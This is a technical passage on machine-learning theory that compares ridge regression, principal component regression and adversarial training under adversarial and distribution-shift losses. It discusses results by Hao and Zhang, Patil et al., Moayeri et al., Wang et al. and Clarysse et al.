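This result may seem to contradict a theorem of Hao and Zhang. Their Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of their result on the minimum-norm interpolator and adds three more. It then states that, for every ridge penalty and every budget α, the sum

excess loss with the penalty / (‖θ‖² × excess loss without it) + adversarial loss with the penalty / α²

goes to infinity as n grows. If a penalty keeps the adversarial loss bounded, the excess loss must therefore become arbitrarily many times larger than the interpolator's. (The paper's comment on the theorem draws its conclusion for a first term that goes to infinity, but the conclusion follows only if that term stays bounded.)

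The extra assumptions require the variances and the true weights to fall slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise not to drown the signal. Any penalty large enough to suppress the stored noise then also shrinks directions that matter for the label. Hao and Zhang measure this with a "cross effective rank",

s_k = (λ_{k+1}θ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}θ_{k+2}² + …) × (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / (‖θ‖²λ_{k+1}²),

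which is large when both signal and variance remain beyond the k-th direction. For a penalty between the smallest and largest useful values, the proof bounds the product of the bias and the squared length of the weights from below by a constant times σ²‖θ‖²s_k/n, where k is roughly the number of directions that the penalty leaves alone. A large s_k therefore rules out making both factors small.

The worked example does not meet this condition. No signal lies beyond the fifth direction, so s_5 is zero, and s_k is at most 6 for smaller k. The theorem requires s_k to reach about 22. The sharp drop in variance after the fifth direction lets a penalty suppress the noise but not the signal.

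Even where the theorem applies, it concerns how fast the excess loss falls. In Hao and Zhang's example, λ_j = j^{−(1+1/√n)}, σ² = n^{−1/4}, and the true weights satisfy θ_j² = 1/(j log²(j+1)). Ignoring logarithms, the interpolator's excess loss falls like n^{−1/2}. With P = n^{5/8}, the noise part of the squared length is at most nσ²(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)/P². The variances sum to about √n, so this bound stays constant. The excess loss still goes to zero, roughly like n^{−3/8}.

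Ridge regression thus achieves a vanishing excess loss and a bounded adversarial loss in that example. It gives up a factor of n^{1/8}, which is about 3 for ten thousand examples and 10 for a hundred million. Hao and Zhang say their result shows that no penalty makes both losses small, but their theorem proves something weaker. They also note that the trade-off disappears if the true weights are very short, because shrinking them then does little harm.

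### The best penalty under a natural shift

A penalty chosen for ordinary data may be wrong for shifted data. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) work out the best penalty when the target covariance differs from the training covariance. They assume that the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion and that all training variances stay above a positive constant, which excludes the long tails needed for benign overfitting.

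In the simplest case the true weights are random, with the same expected square in every direction. The best penalty is then

P = pσ²/‖θ‖²,

with ‖θ‖² at its expected value, whatever the target covariance. This penalty minimizes the average squared weight error in every direction at once, so no reweighting of the directions changes the answer. It also minimizes the average of ‖e‖², which is what an adversary exploits if the label moves with the input. In this case, an analyst who tunes the penalty on ordinary data has also tuned it for a natural shift.

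For fixed true weights the agreement can break down, and the best penalty can even be negative. A negative penalty subtracts from the diagonal of XX' and so lengthens the weights. Patil and colleagues prove that covariate shift never calls for one when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples and equal training variances, the best penalty is negative if

θ'Σ_Tθ > v × (‖θ‖² + (p/(p − n))³σ²),

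where v is the average target variance. (The printed condition divides the signal terms by p but not the noise term. The version here follows from the paper's formula for the loss.) The target must therefore vary more than average along the true weights, by a margin that depends on the noise.

A negative penalty can help because the interpolator has already shrunk the signal. With twice as many features as examples, it keeps, on average, half of each true weight. If the target has extra variance along θ, the missing half adds more to the loss than it did on the source, and restoring some of it can lower the target loss even though this adds noise.

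Resisting an adversary requires the opposite correction. Suppose p = 2n, both large, with training variances of 1, ‖θ‖ = 1, σ² = 0.01, and a target variance of 4 along θ and 1 elsewhere. The best penalty for the target is about −0.13n. Compared with no penalty, it lowers the excess loss on the target from 1.26 to 1.08, but raises the squared length of the fitted weights from 0.51 to 0.80 and the squared length of the weight error, ‖e‖², from 0.51 to 0.60. A theorem in the same paper confirms the conflict. If the target has equal variance in every direction, so that its loss is ‖e‖², the best penalty is positive whenever p exceeds n.

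Patil and colleagues found the same tendency in a regression that predicts the value of a handwritten MNIST digit. On their scale, the best penalty was 1.03 when the test set included all digits, 0.48 when they removed the fours, zero when they removed the threes and fours, and −0.48 when they removed the twos, threes and fours. Removing digits by label can change the relation between image and label, so this is not a pure covariate shift. They also show that a change in the true weights can make a negative penalty best even with fewer features than examples. For example, if every true weight doubles, larger fitted weights are an advantage.

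Nguyen and colleagues found that extra training data could raise the loss after a change in the true weights. Patil and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in their setting if the penalty is the best one for the target at each sample size. Choosing that penalty requires knowing the target loss, and they leave open how to estimate the best penalty from data.

### Dropping the low-variance directions

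In the worked example, principal component regression did slightly better than ridge regression on fresh samples and against the adversary, and far better when the variance of the low-variance directions rose to 1. It gives those directions a little weight, but only because the five directions it estimates from 100 examples tilt slightly towards them. Tang and colleagues' rates for principal component regression depend on the same advantage, and also assume that the signal lies outside the low-variance directions, as it does in the example.

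If it does not, the cost depends on how much the data could have revealed about the dropped weights. Suppose there are many more examples than features. Keeping direction j in a least-squares fit leaves a squared weight error of about σ²/(nλ_j), and dropping it leaves an error of θ_j². Dropping is therefore better if

nλ_jθ_j² < σ².

A natural shift multiplies both errors by the same target variance, so it widens the gap between them without moving the break-even point. If the label is updated after an adversarial perturbation, the adversary also has the smaller squared error to exploit when the inequality holds. Only an adversary that keeps the old label gives a further reason to drop a direction, because removing a weight always shortens the weight vector.

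When features far outnumber examples, principal component regression may lose little by dropping the low-variance directions. Suppose the true weights in the worked example also had a part of length 1 spread over the 10,000 low-variance directions. The interpolator would recover only about 1% of it, since 100 examples span only about 1% of those directions, and principal component regression would miss nearly all of it. The missing signal would add about 1 to either estimator's loss on a target with variance 1 in every direction, but the interpolator's stored noise would add another 96. Missing signal can add at most its own squared length to the squared weight error, while stored noise has no such limit.

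It remains difficult to choose how many directions to keep. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that truncation gives both accuracy and robustness if the variances or the weights fall fast enough, but they call the choice of cutoff unnatural because the analyst does not know the eigenvalues. In the worked example, the cutoff is easy to see because the five largest eigenvalues of XX' are around 100 and the rest are around 1. When the variances fall slowly, there is no such gap. Loss on fresh samples is also a weak guide to the cutoff, because errors in directions that barely vary have little effect on that loss.

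### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on perturbed training inputs. For linear regression with a Euclidean budget, its objective for a weight vector b is

the average over training examples of (|y_i − x_i'b| + α‖b‖)².

With unlimited Gaussian data, this objective depends on b only through the mean squared error and the length ‖b‖. Setting its derivative to zero gives

b = (Σ + cI)⁻¹Σθ,

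where c depends on the budget, the noise and the solution itself. Adversarial training is then ridge regression with a penalty set by the budget, and Hao and Zhang accordingly treat ridge regression as a variant of it.

The equivalence fails on small samples, where a model can fit the labels exactly. At the minimum-norm interpolator every training error is zero, and the absolute value |y_i − x_i'b| has a kink there. Moving away from an exact fit has an immediate cost, while the gain from shorter weights is small if α is small. Working out the condition for a minimum shows that the interpolator remains the solution for every budget up to

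‖θ̂‖ / (n × largest |w_i|),

where w = (XX')⁻¹y. In the worked example this threshold is about 0.04. Training against a budget of 0.03 would therefore return the same weights as no adversarial training at all, although the adversarial loss at that budget is about 0.27 and a ridge penalty of 10 would cut it to 0.07.

Above the threshold, the weights shorten slowly as the budget grows. A rough calculation for a budget of 0.1 gives an adversarial loss of about 0.7 and a squared length of about 40, compared with squared lengths of 97 for the interpolator and 1.6 for the ridge fit. The objective understates the value of shorter weights because it uses training errors, which a model can make small by memorizing noise. An analyst who wants protection at a given budget may have to train against a much larger one or use a ridge penalty.

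### The trade-off with unlimited data

A trade-off between ordinary and adversarial loss remains even when label noise does not affect the learned weights. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* studies this trade-off with a fixed number of features and infinitely many examples, for an adversary that shifts the whole test distribution within a Wasserstein ball of order 2. The paper minimizes weighted sums of the two losses to find all the weight vectors for which no other choice lowers one loss without raising the other.

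For linear regression these solutions also have the ridge form, since both losses depend only on the mean squared error and ‖b‖. Consider a single feature with variance 1, a true weight of 1, noise of variance 1 and an adversarial budget of 0.5. The true weight has an ordinary loss of 1, including the noise, and an adversarial loss of 2.25. Shrinking the weight by 20% raises the ordinary loss to 1.04 and lowers the adversarial loss to 2.02. The lowest adversarial loss, 1.87, requires shrinking the weight by 58%, which raises the ordinary loss to 1.33. A little shrinkage lowers the adversarial loss much more than it raises the ordinary loss, because only the ordinary loss is flat near the true weight.

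This trade-off exists only because the label stays fixed, and it also depends on the task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* reports that a single linear classifier is optimal for both losses when there are two Gaussian classes and distance is Euclidean. The trade-off does occur in regression on random features.

### Spurious features

Shrinkage can also make a model worse under a natural shift, by moving weight onto spurious features. These predict the label in the training data only because they are correlated with core features, which influence the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features and so harms the model when the correlation breaks. They prove a convex closed formula for the adversarial loss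 under any norm and use it to show that the minimizer can put weight on spurious features. They then compute solutions numerically to find how the effect varies.

An example with two features is enough to show the mechanism. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the label equals the core feature plus noise of variance 0.01. With unlimited data, least squares gives weights of (1, 0), and adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 1 gives about (0.47, 0.13).

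This follows from the eigenvectors, which are the sum and the difference of the two features. The difference varies less, so the penalty shrinks its weight more and moves the solution towards the sum, which weights the features equally. If the correlation disappears in the target, the difference varies more than it did in training, and the excess loss rises from 0.23 to 0.30. A model trained the same way on the core feature alone has a loss of 0.25 before and after this change. Principal component regression on the sum alone moves the weights further, to (0.5, 0.5), and its loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

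Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game between the model and the adversary. If the model uses only core features, the adversary can concentrate its whole budget on them, so the model does better by spreading its weights over more features. The researchers computed solutions for two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the adversary's budget, whether the budget limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the sum of its absolute changes. In the second case, the penalty depends only on the largest weight, so a smaller weight on a spurious feature adds nothing to the penalty.

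If the budget instead limits the largest change to any feature, the adversary can change every feature at once, so spreading the weights no longer weakens the attack. The penalty is then on the sum of the absolute weights, which favors using few features. In the two-feature example, the spurious feature gets a nonzero weight only if its standard deviation is more than twice the core feature's, which makes its covariance with the label larger than the core feature's. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that reliance on spurious features appeared under this norm once they scaled those features up.

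After random noise was added to the matrix that generates the features, breaking the correlations, models trained on all features were always more vulnerable than models trained on core features alone. Before the shift, either kind could have the lower loss.

### Tests on image classifiers

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ResNets of two sizes, ten trained against Euclidean budgets and ten against per-pixel budgets. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so they divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. This ratio was about the same for all networks on blur, noise and similar corruptions, which affect objects and backgrounds alike. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet changes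 the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as their backgrounds, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of backgrounds.

A more specific test used artificial images. Each image's background was replaced with one from the same class or a random one, and the test measured how much accuracy fell from the first case to the second. Nine of the ten networks with Euclidean budgets lost more accuracy than the normally trained network of the same size, compared with five of the ten with per-pixel budgets. For the larger ResNet, the relative loss was 18.9% at the largest Euclidean budget and 9.7% after normal training.

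The Waterbirds test involved a linear estimator directly, because Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and fitted only a final linear layer. In 95% of the training images, water birds appear over water and land birds over land. Breaking this match between bird and background lowered accuracy more for all ten networks with Euclidean budgets and for six of the ten with per-pixel budgets. The stronger effect of Euclidean budgets agrees with the linear theory, but the 20 networks share two architectures and one training set, so their results are not independent.

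Two measures of sensitivity gave different results for adversarial training with per-pixel budgets. The training made networks rely relatively less on the object in a ten-class task but not in the original 1,000-class task. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds differ more between the ten coarse classes, which would correspond to spurious features of larger scale, but they did not measure that scale.

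They also showed that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint predicted the class, and trained networks normally. Stronger correlations gave higher accuracy under attack on test images with the same correlation. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Good results under attack can therefore depend on a correlation that a natural shift would remove.

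### When adversarial training reduces the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find conditions under which the effect reverses. They study linear classifiers on data with one core and one spurious attribute. Each attribute determines the sign of a Gaussian feature's mean, and the feature is more separable when its two possible means are farther apart relative to its spread. The spurious attribute matches the label with probability ζ in training and 1/2 in testing.

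Full adversarial training recomputes the perturbations at every step, which makes it hard to analyze. Wang and colleagues instead fit a classifier to clean data, perturb the training inputs once against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers' accuracy on the balanced test data.

When the budget limited the change to each feature, the perturbed data improved accuracy over a broad range of separabilities if the spurious correlation was moderate. If the correlation was strong, they helped only when the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was more separable and strongly correlated with the label, the perturbed data could reduce accuracy under either this budget or a Euclidean one.

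A rough calculation for a least-squares classifier explains the pattern. It assumes that both features have unit variance around their means, which have sizes μ₁ for the core feature and μ₂ for the spurious one. Their covariances with the label are then μ₁ and (2ζ − 1)μ₂. A perturbation of size ε per feature lowers both covariances by ε, which is a larger proportion of the smaller one. At ζ = 0.6 the spurious covariance is only 0.2μ₂, so the spurious feature usually loses the larger share and the second classifier relies on it less. At ζ = 0.95 the spurious covariance is 0.9μ₂, so the core feature has to be about as separable as the spurious one for the same result. The same comparison of covariances determined whether the spurious feature got any weight in the two-feature regression.

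A Euclidean perturbation instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Examples in which the spurious attribute contradicts the label add variance to the spurious feature, so least squares gives that feature less weight than it would based on its covariance with the label alone. The perturbation then weakens the core feature proportionally more, and the estimator relies more on the spurious one. Euclidean perturbations produced no consistent gains in the simulations of Wang and colleagues.

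The two papers are therefore compatible. Both find that Euclidean budgets tend to increase the reliance and that the effect of per-feature budgets depends on the features. But the evidence for a benefit is still limited. The theoretical comparison uses a budget of only 0.01, and the experiments use synthetic data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training on the same data did give similar results. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer could not easily tell in advance which case applies.

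### Too few examples

Adversarial training can even lower the accuracy under attack that it is meant to improve. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier with fewer examples than features and no label noise. The first feature is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 features are standard Gaussian noise. The adversary can change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so it can weaken the signal but not reverse it.

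Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If the training adversary has a budget ε, the weight on the signal is proportional to r − 2ε, and the weights on the noise features have a combined length proportional to 2γ. Here γ is the margin that the noise features alone can provide, roughly √((d − 1)/n). A larger training budget therefore reduces the classifier's use of the only informative feature. Its error rate under an attack with budget ε′ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below

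−(r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε′)/γ,

which rises with ε.

With 1,000 features, 50 examples, r = 12 and a test budget of 4.5, for example, the formula gives an error rate under attack of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training with the same budget. In high dimension, the training examples lie far apart in the noise features, so the classifier can separate them by memorizing those features. Adversarial training weakens the signal, which makes the classifier rely more on memorization.

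The theorem depends on an attack aimed at the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extended it to small perturbations with a limit on the sum of absolute changes, but it does not cover Euclidean attacks on stored noise, against which shorter weights do help. They also observed the effect on CIFAR-10 images when the adversary could black out a two-by-two-pixel patch. Adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than ordinary training when both used a small subset of the data, and a lower error when both used a large one.
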